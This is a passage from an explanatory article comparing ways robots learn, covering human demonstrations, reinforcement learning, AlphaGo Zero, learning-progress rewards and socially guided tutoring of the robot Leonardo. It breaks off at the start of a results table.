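# Learning from experience or from human instruction: should a robot be left to develop without human contact?

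## What it means for a robot to learn with or without people

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine gets its behaviour from recorded examples or practice, instead of following a program that an engineer has written step by step. People can guide the robot through a task, correct its mistakes and score its attempts, or they can leave it to find out what works by trying things. Some researchers would go further and keep a learning system away from people, and from everything people have written or filmed, while it develops.

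Both ends of that range have substantial funding in 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by former DeepMind researcher David Silver, wants to build a "superlearner". According to CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*, the system would discover knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills upward, without relying on data produced by people. Robots that handle objects, however, mostly learn from people. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on generating training data, calls imitation learning the dominant approach in that field, and *RDGen* (2026) reports that most large robot-learning datasets consist of demonstrations people collected, typically by operating real robots remotely.

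Demonstrating tasks to a robot is repetitive work. In *Circuit training*, Ruwitch (2026) reports on a visit to a centre a couple of hours west of Shanghai, where a twenty-year-old guided a humanoid on wheels to pick up paper cups and drop them in a bin while a colleague took them out and put them back on the counter. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The manager of a large Beijing centre explains in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* that the repetition is needed because even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data.

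The same robot can learn to walk on its own and learn to use its hands from a person, so companies don't divide neatly into the two camps. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that basically every maker of humanoids teaches walking by trial and error in a simulator, and that companies look for human demonstrations to teach manipulation.

### Policies, scripts and two ways to learn

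A robot learns a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network. For example, a kitchen robot's only job might be to hand a mug to a person. Many times a second, its policy receives camera images and the current angles of the arm's joints, and outputs the next small movement.

The oldest way to get such behaviour is scripted instruction, which involves almost no learning. A programmer writes the behaviour in advance as rules, motions or step sequences. In *Developmental Robots*, Weng and Zhang describe how a designer usually analyses the task, decides how to represent it inside the machine, and writes a program for that task only. The robot may still tune some numbers from data, but the designer has already decided what those numbers stand for.

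Imitation learning replaces the written steps with demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing the task or steering the robot through it. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains how a recording becomes a lesson. While a person operates the arm, the system logs the state of the robot together with the camera images. Training then takes one moment from the log, has the network predict the next action (a set of joint angles, for instance), compares the prediction with what the person really did, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the quantity to shrink is

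L(π) = −E[ log π(a | s) ]

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the policy is from matching the person, and π is the policy. The state s is the situation as the robot's sensors register it, and a is the action the person took in that state. The expression π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. E is the average over all pairs of s and a in the demonstrations, and log is the natural logarithm. If the robot has only a handful of possible moves and the policy gives the demonstrator's move a probability of 0.9, that moment adds about 0.1 to the loss before averaging. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026), which credits the method to Pomerleau in 1991, writes the same objective without the minus sign and maximises it. Current robot models extend the formula slightly. In *RL²-VLA* (2026), for example,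 the state is images plus a written instruction, and the action is a short sequence of upcoming movements.

Reinforcement learning needs no example of the task. It trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, the number that tells a learner how well it did. In the form that *Physical AI* (2026) gives, the goal is to make the expected return as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

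J(π) is the average return of policy π. Time steps are numbered by t, from 0 at the start of an attempt to T − 1 at its end, where T is the number of steps allowed, and Σ sums over all of them. The reward at step t is rₜ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so multiplying by γ to the power t makes late rewards count for less than early ones. E is again an average, here over many attempts, because attempts vary. If the kitchen robot earns 1 when the mug is safely in the person's hand and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.99, then a handover at step 50 adds about 0.61 to the return and one at step 100 adds about 0.37. Training therefore favours the faster pass, even though no one instructed the robot to hurry.

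The imitation loss does not measure whether the mug arrived. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, so a demonstrator's fumble counts as the right answer. *RDGen* lists jitter, delay and hesitation among the noise that human operators leave in their recordings. The return has no term for how a person would have done the job. It is also averaged over situations that the policy itself brings about, whereas the imitation loss is averaged over situations that people recorded. A copied policy can therefore drift into states that no demonstration covers, where its errors build up.

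Demonstrations can also supply the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains what an expert did, then uses it to train a policy. The textbook notes that this problem has no unique answer, because several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a person who tilts the mug's handle toward the guest might be trying to be polite or avoiding the hot side.

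### The routes by which people shape a learner

Human contact means any way people shape a learner after it is built. Demonstrations are the most obvious example, but there are several others. People also shape the robot before it is first switched on.

The kitchen robot's builders chose its body and its architecture, meaning the layout of its network and memory. Joanna Bryson, writing about a humanoid project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), goes further than most and deliberately counts hardware design as learning. In *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, she defines learning as any process that gives an agent a new behaviour it can perform by itself. For example, if a robot keeps getting stuck in holes, its builders can make it too large to fall in, so it no longer has to learn to avoid them. Whether the kitchen robot has two fingers or five likewise determines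 much of how it will handle mugs.

People also choose the environment a robot learns in, and a robot cannot learn about wet floors if its environment has none. According to Understanding AI, companies that teach robots to walk simulate thousands of kinds of terrain, and a group at the Allen Institute for AI built 94,200 simulated environments for its manipulation work.

Reward is a human choice too. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, says that the person training the model establishes it. If a robot that starts out moving at random never succeeds, there is no success to reinforce, so designers add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as some points for touching the mug, more for lifting it, and more again for bringing it near the hand. Understanding AI notes that this "reward shaping" takes a lot of labour and transfers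 poorly from task to task. With intrinsic motivation, the learner generates its own reward for novelty or for getting better at prediction, so the reward is no longer tied to the task, but a designer still has to define what counts as novel.

Corrections and ratings both require a person to watch the robot. A teacher who corrects the robot steps into an attempt and shows what should have happened, while a teacher who rates it only judges the attempt. Weng and Zhang gave their robot's teacher a "good" button and a "bad" one to press at the right moment, and also let the teacher move the robot's arm directly, much as an adult guides a child's hand in writing. A rating carries far less information than a demonstration, because the robot must still work out what a better movement would have been. But rating requires less of the teacher, who may recognise a good handover without being able to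 steer a robot through one.

People tend to forget that a robot can also learn from human company. A robot that shares a kitchen with a family keeps getting evidence about where people stand, how they reach and when they change their minds, even if nobody is teaching it. It can use this evidence to build a human model, which is what it has learned about how people think, choose and react.

The last route is learning from text and video that people made, often for other purposes. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and a written instruction into movement. *PRISM* describes their training as a mix of web-scale pictures and text with large collections of robot demonstrations. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) attributes the growing use of video to cost, because robot demonstrations are prohibitively expensive to collect at scale,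 while recordings of people are not. One start-up, Shift, offered free apartment cleaning in New York so that it could film its cleaners with cameras under the brims of their caps. *RDGen* cautions that video does not record force or touch and that human hands do not match robot grippers. Even so, a robot may owe much of its competence to people who have never had contact with it.

### One mug, four upbringings

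The kitchen robot can acquire its one skill through scripting, tutoring, solo practice or full isolation. Scripting uses few of the routes described above, because the programmer writes the behaviour directly. Tutoring can use all of them, solo practice fewer, and full isolation fewer still.

Under scripting, a programmer specifies every step. The arm moves to a marked spot on the counter, closes its gripper with a set force, moves to a point at chest height, waits until a wrist sensor detects a pull, and opens the gripper. This works for the case the programmer had in mind, but it does not cover a seated guest until someone adds a rule for that.

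In tutoring, a person uses hand controllers to steer the same arm through the handover several hundred times while a colleague plays the guest. The recordings capture habits that nobody thought to write down, such as slowing the arm as the other hand comes near. After the first round of training, the tutor watches the robot try, takes over when it lets go too early, and adds the corrected attempt to the data. Another colleague might mark the better of two handovers, repeating this for many pairs.

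In solo practice, the robot arm learns to hand over a mug with no tutor present. Engineers put a copy of the arm into a simulated kitchen, with a moving, hand-shaped target to receive the mug. They write a reward that gives a point when the target has hold of the mug and deducts for spills. The arm's first attempts are close to random, but after enough of them it may settle on a grip that no tutor would have used. Whether it passes the mug gently depends on whether the engineers included a term for force in the reward.

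Full isolation also removes the hand-shaped target. The simulated world contains vessels, liquids, shelves and perhaps other machines, but no human figure, and the network starts from random numbers, with no prior training on text or film. The robot might be rewarded for moving a full cup without disturbing the liquid, or it might have an intrinsic reward. It could become very good at carrying mugs and could learn to pass them to another robot, but it would not encounter a human hand until the day it started work.

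| Route of human influence | Scripting | Tutoring | Solo practice | Full isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and architecture | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Choice of environment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | no, the script replaces it | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Demonstrations | no | yes | no | no |
| Corrections | as edits to the code | yes | no | no |
| Ratings | no | often | no | no |
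| Company | no | yes | sometimes | no |
| Human-made text or video | no | usually | sometimes | no |

Scripting gives people the tightest control over what the robot does, but the robot learns almost nothing about people from it, because the knowledge of guests and hands stays with the programmer. People's control over the robot is therefore separate from the robot's knowledge of people, and a proposal to cut human contact can reduce either one without reducing the other.

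Even when a robot learns in full isolation, people decide on its body, its world and its reward, so "no human contact" is a matter of degree. Enthusiasts' own descriptions show this. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement and therefore not a neutral source, promises a system with no pre-training and no imitation, but places it in "a world built to teach it", which somebody has to build. People were also involved in the standard example of a robot that learned by itself. The company Figure taught its humanoid to walk over millions of simulated attempts, but its engineers had first programmed the robot's digital twin, and the feedback came from rules in their software.

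People also influence an isolated robot when they revise its training between runs. An engineer who watches a finished run, dislikes how the robot moves, changes the reward and starts again has corrected the robot, though slowly and without touching it. After fifty such rounds, the policy can reflect a good deal of human taste even if it has never been given a demonstration. Strict isolation would have to limit how often designers may look at the results and revise the training.

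The mug task involves a person, so someone must supply a simulated hand for the robot to practise with alone. If the hand's movements come from recordings of real people, the robot is still learning indirectly from human data. If they come from simple geometric rules, the robot practises with a partner that never hesitates or reaches for the wrong side, as a real person might. A robot that only has to walk, or stack crates in an empty warehouse, doesn't need a simulated partner, so it could much more easily learn without human contact.

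### Earlier plans for raising a robot

The idea that a machine might develop its abilities over time is as old as the field, and early versions of it assumed that the machine would have teachers. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed writing a simple program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing a more complex program to simulate an adult's. The machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments. Turing thought these would be too slow on their own, so he also wanted the teacher to be able to give it instructions in a symbolic language.

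Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed MIT's Cog project in 1993. Cog was a humanoid robot, and its builders worked from the hypothesis that human-level intelligence requires long experience of interacting with humans, as infants have. Bryson described the challenge as starting with an agent that has no behaviour and ending with something that behaves like a human, "or at least a child". She also observed that in the early months a baby gets what it wants most reliably by signalling to a caregiver, since it can do so little for itself. For such a learner, other people are a way to act on the world as well as a source of lessons. The project had stopped by 2003 without fully testing its hypothesis.

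Juyang Weng and colleagues stated the developmental idea most explicitly in 2001, under the name "autonomous mental development". Weng and Zhang use two equations to show how it differs from ordinary robot programming. In the ordinary case, A = H(Ec, T), where a human developer H produces the agent A from a given task T and the ecological conditions Ec, such as whether the robot will operate on land or under water. In the developmental case, A(0) = H(Ec), where A(0) is the agent when someone first turns it on. The second equation has no T because the programmer does not know what the robot will learn and writes only a general program that governs how it develops.

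The human developer stays in both equations, and other people join in after the robot's "birth". The teacher can then no longer directly access its internal representation and can affect the robot only as part of its surroundings, through its sensors and limbs. Weng and Zhang describe people who "raise" the robot through "robot sitting" and "robot schools". The teacher typically takes one task at a time and decides for each whether to guide the arm by hand or let the robot try and press the buttons. The robot uses the skills it learned early to learn later ones.

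## The case for letting the agent learn from its own experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton think that dependence on human teaching will hold learning machines back, whereas Weng and Zhang expected people to raise their robot one skill at a time. Sutton has worked on reinforcement learning since the 1980s and won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) describes Silver as one of the most dogmatic proponents of reinforcement learning. He has called it the only way to an AI that could surpass human knowledge.

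In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton predicted that agents would soon improve mainly through experience, meaning data they generate by interacting with their environment. They expect the amount of this data eventually to far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

### Why human data may not be enough

The argument starts from a shortage of human data. Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data that can improve a strong agent. They add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but cite no measurement of it. For robots, money limits the supply, since a company with enough of it can always pay someone to demonstrate a task, such as pouring coffee, another thousand times.

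Even with more demonstrations, an agent that learns only by imitation could not outperform the people it imitates. No human dataset contains a theorem or technology that people have yet to discover. Ratings have the same limit if the rater judges an action before seeing its result, because the agent then cannot discover a strategy that the rater underrates. For example, a tutor might mark down a robot's odd grip on a mug even though the grip spills less. Silver and Sutton would rather base the reward on measured consequences, such as how much the robot spills.

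Silver and Sutton illustrate the limit by imagining agents trained on the human reasoning of earlier periods. An agent from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton think an agent has to do the same. In an interview with Wired, Silver gives a simpler example, a language model trained in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. The people who wrote its training text and rated its answers would all take a flat Earth for granted, so the model could become excellent at flat-earth geography without ever having a reason to doubt that the Earth is flat.

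The flat-earth example is a little too simple, because people write down observations as well as theories. A flat-earth library might include sailors' notes that a ship's hull disappears before its mast, and a model could in principle work out from those notes that something was wrong with the theory. But it could not watch another ship or try a test that no one had thought of, as an agent learning from its own experience could.

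An agent that acts for itself also keeps getting new kinds of data, because as it improves it reaches situations it could not reach before. With a fixed method of generating practice data, it soon has little left to learn. A robot that can't grip a mug collects data only about missing it, but once it learns to grip, it starts to collect data about spilling. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with the checker, without further proofs from people. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

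An agent can learn from its own experience and still have contact with people. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. By that standard, a tutor who corrects a robot's grip adds to the robot's experience, unlike a film shot before the robot existed.

Silver and Sutton have both shown audiences a video of a baby exploring its toys, Silver in Heidelberg (Harris, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, 2025) and Sutton in Singapore (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). A baby can explore toys by itself, but other people have to provide them. The researchers who proposed MIT's Cog also had infants in mind, and they concluded that a robot needs long experience of people.

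### AlphaGo Zero

The founding experiment for this view is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's earlier program had learned first from expert games and then from playing against itself, which is called self-play. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without the expert games, entirely through self-play.

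The program starts with a neural network whose weights are random. For any board position, the network outputs a probability pₐ for each possible move a, and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search that explores 1,600 continuations and uses the network to evaluate the position each one reaches. The search concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a second probability, uₐ. Moves chosen using these search probabilities are usually much stronger than those chosen using the network's probabilities alone.

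When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to shrink

l = (z − v)² − Σ uₐ log pₐ

Here l is the loss for one position, and Σ sums over all possible moves. The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. For example, if the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. It has the same form as the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search in place of the human demonstrator. A better network makes the next search better, so the moves to copy keep improving, whereas the moves in a collection of human games are only as good as their players.

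The program trained for about three days without human intervention, playing 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours Silver and colleagues matched it against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limits as the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, using four of Google's specialised chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

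That score overstates what the team gained by dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength, and merging the move and value networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

The paper therefore includes a fairer comparison. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves in a large set of human expert games. This network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting expert moves, eventually picking the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions. The self-taught player still beat it within the first 24 hours of training, so the network that copied experts more accurately was not the better Go player.

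AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. It later found corner sequences that professionals use, and then came to prefer variants that no one had known. It sometimes learned things in a strange order. Human players learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program mastered them only much later.

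Imitation alone may stop near the level of its source, but a program that begins with imitation can go far past it with practice. AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, used the same learning algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and relied on some hand-designed features. In January 2017 it beat the strongest human professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Starting from nothing produced the stronger player, but the human games and the hand-designed features could each have held AlphaGo Master back, so the experiment doesn't show that human data does lasting damage.

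### What a kitchen lacks

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but Silver and colleagues did give it some knowledge of Go. They supplied the exact rules (including every legal move in every position), a way to score finished games, a network shaped to fit the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. A robot in a kitchen has no exact rules or unambiguous score, and it cannot retry a task without consequences.

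The tree search uses the rules of Go to work out exactly which position follows each move, and the program can't look ahead without them. Lookahead accounts for much of its strength. The fully trained program has an Elo rating of 5,185, but the network alone is rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. A robot has no comparable rules for predicting exactly how the coffee in a mug will move when it tilts the mug by five degrees.

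Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, raised the issue of retries on a 2025 panel with Silver. As Harris reports, Cranmer expects reinforcement learning to work well where experiments are very fast and essentially free, as in Go, but even harmless experiments on a real physical system take time and money. If one attempt to hand over a mug took 30 seconds, a single arm working day and night would need more than four and a half years for 4.9 million attempts. A hundred arms could finish in 17 days, but someone would have to pay for them and clean up the broken mugs.

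Some mistakes do too much damage to be allowed even once. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, told the same panel that an agent could in principle learn to control the magnets that steer the protons, but that an error would melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning isn't always the right solution. He recommended it for areas where mistakes are small and the system can learn from them to avoid big ones. In a kitchen, a robot could safely learn from spilling cold coffee on the counter, but not from spilling boiling water on a guest.

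The score may be the hardest thing to replace. Even in Go, the team had to train the program with a stricter scoring rule, because human conventions are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. A handover has no final position to count, and a robot can deliver a full mug on time and still alarm the person receiving it.

Silver and Sutton concede much of this. They write that earlier reinforcement-learning agents did not make the leap from simulation, where problems are closed and rewards are precise, to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards seem ill-defined. They think agents can make it now, because newer systems act in much richer settings, such as ordinary computer interfaces, and because the world is full of measurable signals that could serve as rewards. They also accept that physical experience is slow. They count this as a possible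 safety benefit, since it may limit how fast an AI could improve itself, but it is a drawback for a company waiting for its robot to learn to carry a mug.

### Practice in a simulator or a learned model

A simulator can supply much of what the kitchen lacks. It can run thousands of copies of the room at once, restart any of them instantly, and score each attempt from the exact positions of the mug and the hand. A broken mug costs nothing. Makers of humanoid robots already teach walking this way, so the approach works for at least one physical skill. Silver and Sutton also list handling a Rubik's cube among reinforcement learning's past successes.

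However, a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, so the flat-earth example works against Silver's side. If flat-earthers write the simulator, an agent will find only evidence that the Earth is flat, however long it sails. The same problem arises in a simulated kitchen if its builders misjudged how wet china slides. The agent still learns from its own experience, but that experience depends on what the builders believed about the world.

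With a learned world model, the agent would develop that theory itself instead of getting it from its builders. Silver and Sutton describe it as a model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including the reward. The agent tries out plans inside the model, acts on the best one, and corrects the model where the result differs from the prediction. For example, the kitchen robot might predict that a fast swing will spill the coffee and choose a slower one. If a few drops spill anyway, it adjusts the model and plans an even slower swing next time.

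There is some evidence that an agent can learn from its own experience. DeepMind's MuZero, a project in which David Silver played a central role according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a model it had learned. This shows that an agent can plan without being given the rules. But MuZero practised on games that it could restart at will and that kept a clear score, so it doesn't show that an agent can learn without restarts or a clear score.

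Errors in a learned model also build up over a long plan, which can't happen when the rules are exact. If each predicted step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 50-step plan is entirely right only about 60% of the time. The robot can limit this buildup by replanning after every step. It will still need real attempts wherever its model is poor, so a world model can reduce the number of broken mugs, but probably not to zero.

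### Learning progress as a reward

A world model lets the robot plan but gives it no reason to practise one thing rather than another. Intrinsic motivation, in which the robot generates its own reward, can supply that reason.

One simple version rewards surprise. The robot predicts what its sensors will register next, and the bigger the error, the bigger the reward. But such a robot could watch television static indefinitely, because it can never predict the next picture. If designers reward accurate prediction instead, the robot can get high rewards by facing a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

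Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, set out a range of such rewards, and one of them avoids both traps. It is proportional to the improvement in the robot's predictions, as *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* explains in a summary of their work. The robot predicts the result of an action, carries out the action and records the error. For each kind of activity, it averages the errors from its latest attempts and subtracts this from the average for the attempts just before them:

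r = e(earlier) − e(recent)

Here r is the reward, called learning progress, and e is the average prediction error over each group of attempts. The robot spends most of its time on the activity with the highest r. It occasionally picks an activity at random to find out whether something else has become learnable.

Suppose a robot's prediction errors range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong), and it can choose between a toy it has mastered, a screen of static and a half-full mug.

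| Activity | Earlier average error | Recent average error | Reward for surprise | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a familiar rattle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tilting a half-full mug | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The robot watches static if it is rewarded for surprise, but tilts the mug if it is rewarded for learning progress, because only its predictions about the mug are improving. It already predicts the rattle well, and it can't learn to predict the static. After more practice, its average error for the mug might fall only from 0.06 to 0.05. The reward is then 0.01, and the robot moves on, perhaps to stacking cups, which it could make no progress on before it knew how to hold one.

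In practice, average errors vary by chance. Ten looks at the static might give an average error of 0.52 and the next ten 0.47, which produces a false reward of 0.05. The error is just as likely to rise in the following comparison, so averaging over more attempts helps, but the robot then takes longer to notice real progress. The robot also has to keep a separate record for each activity. If it only compared its latest error with the previous one, it could earn a reward by turning from the static to a blank wall, which is easier to predict.

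Oudeyer, Kaplan and two colleagues at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris tested the idea on a real robot. In *The Playground Experiment* they report that the robot's activities became more complex without outside direction and that it went through a developmental sequence that nobody had designed. The order came from the robot's record of where it was improving, whereas Weng and Zhang had left the order of lessons to a teacher.

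This is good support for self-directed practice but poor support for isolation. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) put a robot among objects that communicated and objects that did not, to explore the hypothesis that children discover communication through play. People are harder to predict than a rattle but easier to predict than static, so a robot that seeks learning progress may well turn to them if they are in the room.

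Rewarding a robot for learning progress also doesn't ensure that it serves coffee. Once the robot can predict what happens in a handover, it gets no further reward for doing one, even if a guest is still waiting for coffee. A useful robot therefore needs some other reward too.

### Ineffable Intelligence's plan

Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of autonomous learning, but Silver's company aims to use no human data at all. It plans to have its system learn in simulations, where Silver expects people to be able to observe how it behaves.

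The company has raised $1.1 billion to try this. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners co-led the round, which PYMNTS's *DeepMind Vet's Ineffable Intelligence AI Startup Raises $1.1 Billion* dates to 27 April 2026, and Kahn reports a valuation of $5 billion. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) is also backing the company. By September, according to Kahn, Ineffable had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that could beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. The team has an outstanding record in games, where reinforcement learning already worked.

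Sutton seems to be taking a different approach. He has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that the two consider synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of the world. If they are right, a robot trained in a simulated kitchen will have to keep learning in a real one.

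Getting an agent to keep learning from experience may be difficult. In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton judged that today's technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. Two months later, NUS News reports, Sutton told an audience in Singapore that most existing algorithms still could not learn continually, and that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. AlphaGo Zero avoided this, but it had to learn only one game, and the rules never changed. Sutton now calls the problem "totally curable". A household robot would be a fair test, because it would have to learn to use a new coffee machine without forgetting how to hand over a mug.

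## The case for instructing and tutoring the robot closely

When a household robot has to use a new coffee machine, its maker could send it a program for that machine, or its owner could show it which button to press. Either way, it should break fewer mugs than a robot that learns by trial and error. Supporters of scripting want an engineer to program the robot's behaviour so that someone knows in advance what it will do. Supporters of tutoring want ordinary people to show the robot what to do, correct it and arrange its lessons, much as they would for a child.

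### Writing the behaviour down

With scripted instruction, an engineer can read in the program what the robot will do before it moves. If a line in the program limits the arm's speed, an inspector can find and test it. After an accident, the engineer can often trace the fault to one rule and change it. A neural network has no such rule to edit. The engineer can retrain it on more examples, but must then retest everything, because retraining may also change behaviour that was fine before.

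Scripting still suits factory robots that repeat one job behind a fence. A fixture holds every car door in the same position for welding, and a switch on the gate stops the arm if anyone walks in. The builders have removed most of the variation, so the script only has to cover a few cases. The operator may not have to type it. Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues (2010) point out in *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning* that operators in industrial robotics commonly program a robot by moving it through a motion and recording the path for playback.

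Engineers also have good reason to script safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone interrupts a light beam or presses the emergency button. Such a rule has one or two inputs and one response, so they can test every combination. A robot should not have to learn by trial and error when to stop. A scripted rule can also override a learned policy, so a robot that learns to pour coffee can still have a fixed limit on how fast it swings the pot.

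A kitchen presents far too many situations to test this way. Suppose a good handover depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the guest is seated, whether the mug has a handle and whether a child is in the way. That makes 1,024 situations, and each additional fact doubles the number. Many situations can share a rule, but the programmer has to work out which ones.

A robot can follow its script perfectly and still fail. If a kitchen robot is scripted to let go of a mug when its wrist sensor registers a pull, it will drop the coffee when a guest's sleeve catches on the mug. The designer knew how the robot would respond to a pull but didn't know that a sleeve would cause one.

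Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) argue in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* that engineers cannot program a service robot in advance with every skill it will need, so it must be able to learn new ones from ordinary people after it leaves the factory.

### Teaching a robot as people teach each other

Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the MIT Media Lab, and Andrea Thomaz, who did her doctorate in Breazeal's group, developed this idea in the 2000s. They wanted to design the learner around the way people already teach. Most people who buy a robot know nothing about machine learning, but Thomaz and Breazeal observe in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* (2007) that these buyers are very familiar with tutoring and imitation.

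Thomaz and Cakmak argue that social learning is easier for both the person and the robot. People help learners without having to think about it. In research they cite on girls learning to weave, the teachers kept adjusting their support to the girl's skill without realising it. A person's help also narrows the robot's search. When someone points at the lid of a jar, the robot can skip most of the other things it might have tried.

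To give the right help, a teacher has to know how the learner is doing. A teacher can see when a child looks puzzled and explain again, but can't easily tell how a robot with a blank face is doing. Breazeal and Thomaz therefore wanted the robot to show when it was confused, surprised or unsure. They also wanted it to explore by itself when nobody was free to teach it. According to them, most earlier systems kept the level of human involvement fixed, so the robot either learned nothing without a person or made little use of one.

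The researchers tried this on Leonardo, an expressive robot with 65 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). Leonardo had two internal drives, each a number between 0 and 1. The novelty drive rose when something around the robot changed, and kept rising for longer if the change was rare. The mastery drive was the robot's average success rate on the tasks it could start from its current situation.

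These numbers influenced what the robot did next:

- If novelty rose sharply, Leonardo could create a new task, with the change it had just seen as the goal.
- If mastery was low, it could practise a task it already had.
- If novelty was low or mastery was high, it could try another action.

Leonardo learned each task by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for an action that reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The drives affected what Leonardo worked on but, unlike the learning-progress reward described earlier, did not add to its reward.

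A person could influence all of this by talking to the robot or moving its toys. Leonardo was more likely to try an action if the person suggested it, though it might still practise something else. It was also more likely to treat a toy's current state as a goal if the person named that state. Leonardo raised its eyebrows when it created a task, looked at the person after following a suggestion, and looked sad when an attempt failed. Its designers had chosen the expression for each event in advance, so even this tutoring depended on some scripting.

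### Leonardo with a teacher and alone

Thomaz and Breazeal first compared one solo session by the robot Leonardo with one guided session, looking at about 50 actions in each. Leonardo had a toy box with a light, and pressing down switched the light between green and red. Sliding right opened the lid only if the light was green, and sliding left closed it only if the light was red.

When Leonardo worked alone, it learned tasks for all four states (open, closed, green and red), but each task worked only when the box was in a particular place. In the guided session, five of its six tasks came from actions the person had suggested. The person also moved the box around, and Leonardo learned that it could open the lid or turn the light red wherever the box was. This shows how a teacher can help, but one session of each kind is too few to show how often that happens.

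Thomaz and Breazeal then ran a larger comparison, reported in *Experiments in socially guided exploration* (2008) and summarised by Thomaz and Cakmak. Nine people taught Leonardo about a puzzle box with a button, a slider and a switch. The experimenters asked them to make sure the robot learned to turn the light blue, open the lid and play a song. Some of these tasks took several actions. To open the lid, for example, Leonardo had to press the button until the light was white and then move the switch left.

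Leonardo also explored the same box without a teacher, in twelve sessions judging by the reported statistics. Afterwards, the researchers tested in simulation whether it could reach each goal from five different starting states. The table gives the six statistically significant differences.

| Average per session | Alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
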